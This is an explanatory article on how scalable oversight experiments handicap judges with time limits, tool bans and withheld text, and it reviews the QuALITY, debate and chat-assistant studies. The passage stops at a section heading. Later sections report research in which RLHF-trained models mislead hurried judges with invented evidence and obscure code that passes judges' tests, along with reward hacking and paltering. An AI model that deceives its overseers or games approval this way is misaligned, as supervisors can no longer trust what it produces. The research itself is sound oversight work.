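# Limiting judges' time, tools and information in scalable oversight experiments

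## Why researchers weaken judges on purpose

Scalable oversight is the study of methods for supervising AI systems that may know or do more than the people supervising them. Its experiments need a judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer is correct, and the judge has to be weaker than the system being supervised. Researchers often create this weakness by giving judges only minutes or seconds to decide, banning web search, calculators or code execution, or showing them only part of the evidence. A handicap is a limit that researchers deliberately put on a judge.

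Scalable oversight methods are needed because of how companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more frequent. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, called RLHF very effective when human judges can tell good behaviour from bad. They then imagined an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No judge could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, or whether it is safe to run. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, explained that if judges cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still describes the central challenge as getting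 a reliable training signal when human supervision is scarce, limited or less capable than the system.

How well a person can judge depends on the task. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, noted that people can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. People cannot show an oddly built robot how to do a backflip, but they can recognise a good one. Scalable oversight is meant for answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to notice even with the whole answer in view.

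Oversight is hardest to study in models that surpass their human judges. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, observed that no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities, and that oversight techniques were often unnecessary and cumbersome on the models of the day. Waiting for stronger models does not solve the problem, because once a model surpasses everyone, nobody can check whether the judge's decisions are right. An experiment therefore needs a model that is more capable than the judge but less reliable than some other source of correct answers.

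### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to get both in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, so it could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But when a user asked for advice, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. People who knew less medicine than the model had no obvious way to get the better advice out of it.

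Cotra suggested that researchers "sandwich" the model between a group of people less capable than it at some task and a group more capable, and find ways for the less capable group to reproduce the other group's judgements. In one version, expert software engineers train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot code then try to match the result. In another, people who speak only English or only French, perhaps with a dictionary, try to match a translation model that bilingual speakers trained. Cotra expected the weaker group to need help, such as using models to explain technical terms or summarise papers, or splitting a problem among many people.

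A reader commenting under Cotra's post insisted that the experts, and any data from them, stay out of training. Cotra agreed and wrote that she should have stressed this more. The rule matters because the experiment stands in for a future case with no experts. If expert knowledge leaks into the weaker group's work, the group's success is not evidence about a system that nobody can check.

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design with three roles. The non-expert participants are the judges in the experiments that follow. They understand the task and act in good faith, but they lack some skill or knowledge they need to reliably do the task, or supervise a model doing it, without help. The model has most or all of the necessary skills but does not apply them reliably. The experts have all the skills and knowledge the task requires, but they appear only at the end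 of each cycle, to score the non-experts' performance. Until then, the non-experts may not use anything from the experts, including anything the experts have already written.

The design has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust their approach until they are convinced that the model performs well, and the experts then check whether they were right. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and start again. They want a technique that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to correct the non-experts' mistakes when the model surpasses every expert.

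Bowman and colleagues relaxed the sandwiching design for their own experiment. Participants could chat with a fixed model but not retrain it, and multiple-choice questions with known answers replaced live experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question. The researchers acknowledged that this departed from sandwiching, because knowing when a method has become reliable is a large part of the difficulty in real oversight.

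Researchers still use sandwiching, and it does not require handicapping the judge. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup in which lay users specify a website with a model's help, and the resulting requirements document is scored against the website they had in mind. Breaking the job into small multiple-choice decisions scored roughly 5 to 20 percentage points higher than ordinary chat across three models. Language models played the lay users and did the scoring in those tests, so the result is weaker evidence about people than the design suggests.

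### What each handicap removes

A sandwiching experiment works only under three conditions. Judges must do poorly on their own, or there is nothing for the help to improve. The model must be able to supply something useful that the judges lack. The researchers must have an answer they trust, or they cannot score anyone. Bowman and colleagues set out to show that two existing sets of questions met the first two conditions. They left out two of their ten participants, who had beaten the model's best score without help and seemed unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. The researchers conceded that the exclusion makes it harder to see cases in which the model's help achieves nothing.

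Researchers can meet the first condition by recruiting people who lack the relevant knowledge, as in Cotra's examples. Another reader of Cotra's post suggested that it would be easier to take people who could solve the task and give them too little time or withhold some relevant facts. Researchers now have four main ways to handicap judges like this.

A time limit leaves judges' knowledge and skill intact but keeps them from using either fully, because they can't read everything, go back, and test a second idea against the first. Bowman and colleagues set a five-minute limit for QuALITY, a 2021 set of multiple-choice questions on texts of about 5,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes). Reading one of these texts ordinarily takes fifteen to thirty minutes.

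Banning tools makes judges do work they would otherwise hand over to the tools. Without web search, they can use only the facts they remember. Without a calculator, they do arithmetic more slowly and make more mistakes, and if they cannot run code, they have to work out what a program does by reading it. In sandwiching experiments, the ban on search follows from the rule against expert help, because a medical website is expert help in written form.

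A judge without the relevant information may lack the grounds for a decision, however much time and skill it has. Michael and colleagues gave judges questions about stories that the judges could not read, and let the people arguing before them reveal short quotations. The stories were fiction, so general knowledge was of almost no use. Withholding information from judges predates the term "sandwiching". In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate using a small image classifier as the judge and showing it only four or six pixels of a handwritten digit.

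Researchers can weaken a model judge, a language model standing in for a human one, by limiting its computation. They can choose a smaller model or deny the model its chain of thought, the written reasoning it would otherwise produce before answering. Burns and colleagues used a model at the level of GPT-2, from 2019, in place of a human to supervise GPT-4, from 2023. Using a model judge is quick and needs no participants, but a small model's weakness may not resemble a person's. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that reading a debate made human judges more accurate but gave model judges no comparable gain in most settings.

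### The appeal of a handicap, and its price

Handicapping judges makes experiments cheaper. Researchers studying medical advice have to recruit clinicians again every time they revise their technique, but a study with a timer can use ordinary literate adults. Researchers can also adjust a handicap, allowing one minute or ten, or showing a paragraph of a text or half of it, and measure accuracy at each setting. They have no comparable way to adjust how much physics a judge knows.

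The most useful property of limits on judges is that the experimenter can lift them. The same sort of person, without the limit, supplies the right answer, or at least an answer good enough to score by. On QuALITY, a set of questions about stories, Bowman and colleagues could compare their judges with the measured accuracy of people who had read the stories without a time limit. Their other set was MMLU, a collection of exam questions that reaches into specialist subjects. They knew of no measured expert score for it, so they used the MMLU paper's hypothesised figure for a committee of experts.

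A handicap, however, weakens the judge in only one respect. Carro and colleagues object that a real difference in capability is broader than privileged information, access to tools or a chain of thought, and includes things like persuasiveness. Instead of handicapping judges, they had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, argue before lay people about ten scientific and technological developments that few of them would have known well. This design meant writing all 100 pairs of true and false statements by hand, and the team admits that general benchmark scores are a limited measure of how far ahead of the judges the model was.

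Zhou and colleagues offer some support for limiting judges' time. In their account, the people who supervise AI are weak partly because of their situation, since they lack time and attention as well as expertise. If so, a hurried judge resembles at least some real supervisors. Whether a time limit reproduces anything beyond haste is a separate, long-running dispute.

### Measuring what the help achieved

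Three figures describe the outcome of a handicap experiment. Unassisted accuracy is the share of questions that handicapped judges get right without help from an AI. Assisted accuracy is the share that the same kind of judge gets right under the same handicap with AI help, such as a chat or a debate. Reference accuracy is the accuracy of experts, or of judges without the handicap, and serves as the upper benchmark. The gap recovered combines them:

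gap recovered = (assisted accuracy − unassisted accuracy) / (reference accuracy − unassisted accuracy)

Suppose judges answer 50 of 100 questions correctly with three minutes per question, 70 when they can also chat with a model, and 90 with no time limit. The chat recovered (70 − 50) / (90 − 50), or half, of the accuracy lost to the time limit. A value of 0 would mean the chat made no difference, 1 would mean it made up for the whole loss, and a negative value would mean it made judges worse.

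The ratio is easy to misread when the gap is small. If the experimenters in this example relaxed the limit until unassisted judges scored 86 and assisted judges 88, the gap recovered would still be one half, but the chat would have added only two correct answers per hundred questions, which could easily be luck. The ratio also leaves out the model's own score. If the model alone answered 75 questions correctly, judges would have beaten their assisted score of 70 by accepting all its answers. Bowman and colleagues therefore reported the model's accuracy next to that of their participants. With the model's help, participants beat both the model's score and their own unassisted scores.

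The formula comes from Burns and colleagues, who called it "performance gap recovered" and used it for a slightly different purpose, to study a large model trained on labels from a small one, its weak supervisor. They divided the large model's improvement over its supervisor by the improvement it made when trained on correct labels. The measure fails when the large model trained on correct labels is no better than the supervisor. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports such a case on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, where one weak model scored 0.894 and the large model trained on correct labels scored 0.891. The measure fails in the same way when a handicap does not make judges perform worse.

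### Debate and consultancy

A chat is the simplest form of help. In a debate, two AIs or people argue for opposing answers before a judge, who chooses between them. Irving and colleagues based their debate proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they gave a mathematical reason to think a weak judge might be enough.

Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are up to 1,048,576, which is 2 to the power of 20. The judge cannot count them, but can make the debater also state how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the opponent points to that half. The debater must then divide it in the same way. After twenty divisions the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. In complexity theory, a judge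 with limited computing time can solve problems in the class P alone, and those in NP if an adviser supplies an answer that the judge can check. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can solve every problem in PSPACE, which contains both P and NP and consists of the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, and think experiments are needed to find out whether people can judge real debates.

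In a consultancy, one AI or person argues for a single answer, right or wrong, before a judge. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate and gave the consultant the correct answer exactly half the time, so a judge who always agreed would be right only half the time. They consider it a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person faces a single capable source and cannot tell whether it is honest. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how judges come to rely on AI advice, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

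## Time limits on reading a long text

Most of the evidence on hurried judges comes from one set of questions, QuALITY, and a small group of connected researchers. A group at New York University built QuALITY in 2021 and used it for two debate experiments in 2022. Samuel Bowman, a member of that group, then led the Anthropic experiment in which judges could chat with a model. The four time limits were 45 seconds, 90 seconds and, in two cases, five minutes. One team chose five minutes to give judges enough time, while the other wanted them to run out of it.

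### Forty-five seconds to sort the questions

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) was designed to test whether language models could understand a long document, not to study oversight. It needed questions that couldn't be answered with a keyword search. Other builders of hard tests had let writers look for questions that an existing model got wrong. The models of 2021 did so badly on long texts that this would have told the writers little, so the team had them look for questions that people got wrong when short of time.

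About three quarters of the texts were stories, mostly science fiction, from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. The rest were magazine articles and other non-fiction. Twenty-two freelance writers, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, read the texts and wrote ten questions about each text, each with four answer options. Then 45 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, answered the questions under two sets of rules.

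In the untimed version, at least three workers answered each question. They read the whole text first and spent 50 to 60 minutes on a text and its 20 questions. The majority answer, counting the question writer's own, went into the answer key. The team dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most workers found ambiguous or unanswerable.

In the timed version, which Pang and colleagues called speed validation, five workers attempted each question. A worker first read the question and its four options without the text and with no time limit. The worker then pressed a button to see the text for 40 seconds and could skim it or search it for keywords. The text then disappeared, and the worker had five more seconds to choose an answer. A blank counted as wrong. Questions that at least three of the five workers got wrong went into a subset called HARD, which contained 3,360 of the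 6,737 questions (49.9%).

Workers earned 20 cents for each correct answer, which encouraged them to try. Writers earned $1.20 for each clear question that untimed workers answered as intended and most time-limited workers missed, so they had a reason to write questions that were hard to answer by skimming.

A low score under a time limit might only mean that people gave up, so the team included one question of its own in every ten. These catch questions, such as who spoke a certain line, could be answered with a single search of the text. Workers got 83.8% of them right, compared with 48.2% of the writers' questions, where guessing would give 25%. The workers were evidently trying, and 45 seconds was enough to find a phrase but not to understand a story.

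The limit weakened some people more than others, and its effect on the same person changed over time. Accuracy on the writers' questions rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, even though the writers were getting feedback meant to make their questions harder. Pang and colleagues attribute the rise to new search strategies. A worker who has learned what to search for is more likely to answer correctly in 45 seconds, so some questions that entered HARD in the first round would probably not have entered it in the last.

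To measure a reference accuracy, the team gave 367 questions on 20 texts to new readers without a time limit, three per question, and took the majority vote. The vote matched the answer key on 93.5% of the questions, with 97.0% on the easier half and 89.1% on HARD. Later researchers used 93.5% as the score for people without a time limit, but it is the score of three people voting, and one person does a little worse. In the main data collection, a single untimed worker agreed with the key 91.2% of the time, and even that figure is inflated because those workers' answers had helped to set the key.

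### Ninety seconds to read two arguments

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used QuALITY to test whether arguments for opposing answers would help a judge with little time. They reduced each question to the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. Fourteen freelance writers read the texts, then argued for one of the answers in at most 500 characters and picked one to three quotations from the text, or snippets, of at most 250 characters each. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their side, and the bonus was five times larger when that side was wrong.

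The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a reading test. They could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer, and had 30 seconds afterwards to settle on an answer. The team began its pilot at 60 seconds, heard from judges that this left too little time to read the arguments, and chose 90 after also trying 120. Three judges answered each question in each of three conditions:

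- **Passage:** the judge saw the whole text and could search it.
- **Passage and snippets:** the judge also saw the quotations that the writers had picked for each option, and could click on one to jump to its place in the text.
- **Passage, snippets and arguments:** the judge also saw the two written arguments.

About one task in ten was a catch trial. In the passage-only condition, these were the easily searched questions from QuALITY. In the other two conditions, the team attached a snippet or argument from an unrelated question to the wrong option, so that anyone who read it would notice the mismatch. Judges who scored below 60% after at least five catch trials were barred from further tasks, which removed 6.2% of judges. Among judges who did at least five, the median score on catch trials was 88.9%.

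Judges were most accurate with snippets and no arguments, and least accurate with the passage alone. On about half of the questions, both hurried and untimed workers had earlier marked the wrong option as the tempting one. Judges answered 68.0% of these questions correctly with the passage alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so these scores are not comparable to the 48.2% from QuALITY's four-option format.

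The arguments may have failed because judges didn't have time to read them. Two full-length arguments with three snippets each come to about 2,500 characters, or some 400 words. Bowman and colleagues assumed a pace of 5,000 words in 15 to 30 minutes for these stories, at which 400 words take between 70 seconds and two and a half minutes. Yet the median judge answered after 54 seconds with snippets alone and after 57 seconds with both snippets and arguments. Three extra seconds are not enough to read two arguments, so judges must have skipped them or spent less time on the snippets and the text. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them after being misled.

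The time limit does not seem to have been the main obstacle, though. Most judges in every condition finished before it ran out, and judges who took longer on average were no more accurate. The payment scheme, a 15-cent fee per task and 40 cents for a correct answer, encouraged both accuracy and speed. Parrish and colleagues conceded that the limit made the task more artificial than they would have liked. They suspected that the format was to blame, because each writer had argued without seeing the other side, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the misleading argument.

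### Five minutes, set from a pilot

For a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired new writers to produce the missing rebuttals to the existing arguments. Before setting a time limit, they measured how long judges needed.

In the pilot, 32 freelance judges worked through each question in three steps. They gave an answer after seeing the first arguments or snippets, and another after seeing the counter-arguments or further snippets, with no time limit and no access to the text. For a third answer they could look at the text for up to five minutes. The team kept the 16 most accurate judges and used their response times:

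| Step in the pilot | Fastest quarter finished within | Median | Three quarters finished within |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arguments or snippets | 49 s | 73 s | 101 s |
| Counter-arguments or further snippets | 35 s | 56 s | 82 s |
| Full text | 54 s | 117 s | 195 s |

In the main experiment, judges saw the text and the snippets or arguments together, so the team added the 75th-percentile times for finishing with the first arguments (101 seconds) and with the text (195 seconds). They rounded the total of 296 seconds to five minutes per answer so that judges would have enough time even on longer questions. Five minutes was still too short to read a whole story, but the median pilot judge with the text on screen had stopped after less than two minutes.

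The judges answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. At first the bonuses rewarded them for abstaining unless they were at least 60% sure. Judges rarely did so, and several explained in a survey that they disliked looking indecisive or thought their job was to pick an answer. The team then changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure, and reassured judges that frequent abstentions would not cost them the work. These are the results for the second answer, after the counter-arguments:

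| Incentive to abstain | What judges saw | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (60%) | Passage and snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Weak (60%) | Passage, snippets and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strong (75%) | Passage and snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Strong (75%) | Passage, snippets and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Excluding abstentions, judges under the weak incentive were right 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them. Under the strong incentive, they were right 83% of the time either way. Arguments made no statistically significant difference under either incentive. The counter-arguments did no better than the first round, although 90% of those for correct answers and 85% of those for wrong ones responded to the argument they were attacking.

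Time is a weaker explanation here than in the 90-second experiment, because the team chose the time limit for judges who would read the arguments. Parrish and colleagues pointed to the questions instead. In a sample they read closely, some questions had one clearly true answer and one clearly false one, while others asked about mood or meaning and had two defensible answers, one better than the other. A good argument for the wrong answer to the second kind of question is not really deceptive, so a rebuttal has little to expose.

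### Five minutes with a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues also set a five-minute limit, citing the two Parrish experiments and QuALITY as rough precedents, but for the opposite purpose. They wanted to stop judges from reading the story and force them to depend on the model. They told judges not to read the story from start to finish and that five minutes was deliberately too short.

Each question came with four options, a timer, and a chat window with a model that had the full story. The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant from 2022, several generations behind the systems of 2026, so its scores are now only of historical interest. Four judges answered 100 questions with the model's help, then a different 100 using the same interface without the model. Because the unassisted questions came second, anything the judges learned about the task along the way would have raised their unassisted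 scores and made the model look less useful.

Alone, the average judge answered 48.6% of questions correctly. The model got 59.2% when it answered directly. Its best result was 66.9%, when it reasoned through each question 20 times and the final answer came from the attempt that a second, automatic scoring model rated highest. Judges who could chat with the model got 76.8%, and their average confidence rose from 38% to 75%.

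Judges found that the most reliable way to use the model was to ask it for a quotation from the story that contained the answer, then search the story for it. Even when the model only paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that a judge could look up. In one session, the question was what a space patrolman had lost by spending a night in a pleasure palace. The judge asked for an excerpt, then went through the parts of the answer options one by one, asking whether the man was ever mugged, had a girlfriend, or went into rehab. The model replied that he was mugged, but then described an unrelated battle with a space pirate. The judge still chose the right answer. Judges found the model less useful on questions of interpretation, where it tended to make things up or rely on weak hints in the text.

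The snippets in the 90-second experiment had worked in much the same way, by taking judges to the right part of the text, and accuracy rose. On QuALITY, the help that has worked for judges short of time is help with searching, and in both cases the judge could check the result against the story in seconds. Someone supervising a system that knows more than any person may have no such text to search.

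The clock also limited how judges could question the model. Bowman and colleagues set no timer on the MMLU exam questions, where conversations averaged 10.9 turns and judges restarted the model twice per question to see whether it would repeat its answer. On QuALITY, a different group of judges averaged 6.3 turns and almost never restarted it. The MMLU judges also found it helpful to ask about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, which the QuALITY judges tended not to do, perhaps because of the timer. The time limit created the need for oversight but also cut short the questioning being tested, and more patient questioning might have done better than 76.8%.

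Other features of the set-up made the judges' job easier than a real supervisor's. Judges saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked, although judges on the two tasks improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of their assisted work. The instructions also warned judges that anyone who simply asked the assistant for the answer would get less than three quarters right. A person supervising a new system would not know its error rate in advance.

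The time limit barely affected one of the five original judges, the speed-reader whom Bowman and colleagues left out. This judge scored 89% without help, close to the 93.5% of untimed readers, though the researchers could not fully rule out cheating. Including this judge would have raised average unassisted accuracy from 49% to about 57%. The two-turn debate team instead kept the better half of its pilot group as judges. Both choices suited their experiments, but they mean that the two studies' five-minute accuracy figures are not directly comparable.

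Similar scores under very different time limits are another reason not to treat a limit in minutes as a measure of a judge's weakness. Bowman's judges scored 48.6% on four-option questions with five minutes each, and Pang's workers had scored 48.2% with 45 seconds. The people, pay and exact questions differed, and only Pang's workers earned a bonus for every correct answer. Still, if lack of time were the main thing holding judges back, nearly seven times as long should have made a visible difference.

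### The gap recovered

With the formula from the previous section, the average judge in Bowman's experiment recovered

(76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6) = 28.2 / 44.9, or about 63%

of the accuracy lost to the time limit. The researchers also combined the answers of the four judges into a single vote, weighted by confidence. They multiplied the probabilities that the judges gave to each option and took the option with the highest product, so that a judge who was only guessing barely affected the result. The vote scored 50.0% without the model and 86.0% with it:

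(86.0 − 50.0) / (93.5 − 50.0) = 36.0 / 43.5, or about 83%.

The two calculations differ mainly in the numerator, because voting added 9.2 points to the assisted score and only 1.4 to the unassisted one. Voting removes errors that judges make independently, but not errors they share. If four judges who are each right 48.6% of the time made their mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the wrong options, a simple majority vote would be right about 62% of the time. The actual vote got 50.0%, so hurried judges must largely have failed on the same questions, and often chosen the same wrong options. This is to be expected, since the question writers earned a bonus for misleading hurried readers. Low confidence also reduced the benefit of voting, because weighting votes by confidence helps little when everyone is close to guessing.

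With the model's help, each judge held a different conversation and found different quotations, so their mistakes overlapped less. If their errors had been independent, the assisted vote would have been about 93% accurate. It was 86.0% accurate, so the judges still shared some errors, but far fewer than before.

Both percentages are approximate. The 93.5% reference comes from a vote of three untimed readers, so it is a fair comparison for the four-judge vote but too high for one judge. Replacing it with the 91.2% agreement of single untimed workers raises the individual figure from 63% to 66%. Chance has a larger effect, because a score of 86 out of 100 questions has a margin of error of about seven points either way, which alone can move the 83% up or down by about 16 points.

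A judge who accepted every one of the model's direct answers would have scored 59.2% and recovered 24% of the gap. Accepting the best of the model's 20 reasoning attempts would have recovered 41%. The rest of the 63% came from people and the model working together, which is the part that matters for oversight. However, of the 89 assisted votes made with 99% confidence, the highest possible, only 88% were correct.

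### Questions picked because hurried readers missed them

Later debate researchers often started from the HARD half of QuALITY and filtered it further. Michael and colleagues, whose judges never saw the story, took HARD questions on Project Gutenberg stories, kept those that every untimed reader had answered correctly, and dropped those that needed only a sentence or two of context. Khan and colleagues also used only Gutenberg science fiction and questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and described the result as essentially a stricter subset of HARD. Selecting questions this way guarantees the gap between hurried and unhurried readers that a sandwiching experiment needs, but it also biases the size of that gap in several ways.

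Some questions are in HARD by luck. If 60% of hurried workers can answer a question and five of them try it, there is about a one in three chance that at least three will fail and the question will count as hard. Five new workers would probably do better on it. An experimenter who used the original workers' accuracy as the unassisted baseline would therefore set it too low, and would credit the AI's help with an improvement that new judges would have made without it. Bowman and colleagues avoided this by testing unassisted judges themselves, on a random sample from the whole of QuALITY's validation set, about half of which is HARD. Both debate studies led by Parrish also included their own comparison conditions.

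The one-turn experiment contains a trace of this effect. Parrish and colleagues had chosen some wrong options because hurried workers fell for them, and others because untimed readers called them the most tempting. They expected the first kind to fool their own hurried judges most. But when judges had only the passage, they were right 70.2% of the time if only the hurried workers had picked out the wrong option, and 62.5% if only the untimed readers had. The researchers had no compelling explanation. They noted that their judges had more time and fewer options than the original workers, but that does not explain why these questions became the easiest. Chance in the original five-person vote would explain part of the result, since an option that fooled three people by luck is not especially likely to fool the next three.

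Other questions are in HARD for reasons that have little to do with reading time. Untimed readers also did worse on HARD, scoring 89.1% against 97.0% on the easier half. They said that 26.1% of HARD questions needed at least a third of the text, against 21.7% of the easier ones, a small difference for a subset meant to require more reading. The best model that Pang and colleagues tested without the text in 2021 scored 43.3% overall and 38.2% on HARD. Lack of reading time cannot explain that model's lower score on HARD, so part of the difficulty must lie in the wording of the questions and in wrong options that sound right.

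Keeping only the questions that all untimed readers got right removes many of the debatable ones, but it also inflates untimed accuracy. Untimed readers score 100% on such a set because the researchers threw out every question that any of them missed. A new group of readers with unlimited time would probably miss a few, so using 100% as the reference accuracy makes the gap look larger than it is and the share recovered look smaller.

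The selection also limits what can be concluded from the results about haste in general. QuALITY's writers had a financial incentive to write questions that people would get wrong in 45 seconds, and most hurried workers still answered half of the questions correctly. On questions that were not written or filtered to mislead them, hurried judges would probably lose much less accuracy, leaving less for an AI assistant to restore.

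## Time limits on checking a model's answers

The judges in the QuALITY experiments chose between answer options. People who train or review language models more often see one finished answer and have to accept or reject it. Because RLHF rewards a model for winning approval, giving these people little time may also teach the model to write answers whose mistakes take longer to find than the time allowed.

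### Before and after training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave judges a few minutes to check each answer and compared their mistakes before and after the model went through RLHF. The training raises an automatic reward, which developers use because asking a person about every output would cost too much. Wen and colleagues suspected that judges' approval would rise with this reward, while the share of answers that experts with no time limit would find correct stayed the same.

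The study used a reading task and a programming task. The reading task kept only the correct option and the most tempting wrong one from each QuALITY question. A model built on Llama 2, a 2023 open model with 7 billion parameters, chose an option and wrote an argument for it. The programming task used APPS, a 2021 collection of algorithm problems with an average of 34 tests each. Another 7-billion-parameter model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Both models are far weaker than 2026 systems.

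The reading task had two rewards. One imitated judges who had no time limit when they assessed arguments about QuALITY questions for Khan and colleagues. The other imitated users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers to their own prompt. Neither reward was based on people working under the three-minute limit that the final judges faced.

Nobody had collected enough human judgements of programs to build a similar reward, so the team ran a pilot to see how people checked code. Participants wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs. The team therefore rewarded a program for passing its two simplest APPS tests, defined as those that the most programs from the untrained model could pass. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' later decisions, almost as high as the correlation between judges (0.63). Full correctness had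 a lower correlation with the judges' decisions, at 0.49.

The reading judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per question, with the story on screen. The programming judges were 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could write their own test cases and run the code. The web page blocked copying so that they could not paste a program into ChatGPT. Wen and colleagues had originally hired 45 readers and 20 programmers. They dropped readers who did badly in training, especially those who agreed blindly with the model, and programmers who cheated or were careless.

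The team based both time limits on earlier work. It cited Chatbot Arena and the two-turn debate experiment by Parrish and colleagues for the reading limit, and a 2016 study of how people debug code for the programming limit. The reading limit only loosely matches the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, which gave judges five minutes.

Each judge rated their confidence that the answer was correct from 0% to 100%, in steps of 25 points, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that judges approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the two rates covered the same questions.

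| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judges of QuALITY arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

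The models' correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first reading set-up, judges ended up wrong more often than chance. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two reading set-ups and for 90% of the programmers, so the increase was not caused by a few gullible people.

The judges' comments explain part of the change. Before training, the reading model often argued for one option and then began defending the other, or invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, it argued consistently for one option and invented evidence that sounded relevant. Programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges gave up following the code and relied on tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program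 for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clear structure revealed the error.

### Which limit stopped the judges

Judges on the reading task used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, so the limit clearly constrained them. At the pace Bowman and colleagues assumed for these stories, three minutes is enough to read between a tenth and a fifth of the text. Wen and colleagues offered the time data as evidence that judges had not put less effort into checking the trained model's answers, but the data cannot show this for the reading task, because judges who wanted to work harder had no extra time.

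Programmers spent an average of 540 of the 600 seconds allowed on programs from the untrained model, and 558 on programs from the trained one. At least half of the judgements must therefore have taken more than eight minutes, so the time limit was close to binding for them too. They wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, for the trained model's programs, but still made more mistakes judging them. Although they could run the code, they did not have enough tests that would expose the errors, and thinking of such tests takes skill as well as time.

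Wen and colleagues used one time limit per task and did not vary their judges' ability, which they list as a limitation. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of skill and time any further, and it remains unclear whether such errors would disappear with more time.

Haste alone does not explain the large increases in judges' errors, which also required a reward that a wrong answer could earn. For comparison, the team trained further models on true correctness, rewarding a reading model only for the right option and a programming model only for passing every test, and had judges check 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, the false positive rate increased far less than under the other rewards, and approval rose slightly or fell. The reading model was not rewarded for its explanations, and judges often answered that they were unsure.

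### A dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) doubt that the training was sound. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report major bugs in the code. They argue that these bugs made the RLHF set-up unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. This is the closest work to a replication, though they describe their evidence as partial. They think the bugs alone are enough to threaten the conclusions.

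Wen and colleagues' summary of their training data lists the question and answer options as the model's input for the reading task, but not the story. If that list is complete, the model could not consult the story during training, and inventing plausible evidence was one of the few ways it could earn more reward. A company training a model to answer questions about a document would normally show it the document.

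The dispute matters for estimating how much RLHF misleads people in practice, but much less for estimating what hurried judges can catch, because the figures from before RLHF hardly depend on the disputed step. Before RLHF, judges who had three minutes with the story on screen accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers from a small 2023 model, and experienced programmers who had ten minutes accepted 30% of the wrong programs from another small model.

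*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern using a different method. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top rating of 5, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). These results support the general worry about training for approval, but they are not evidence about time limits.

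### Solutions written for a smaller checker
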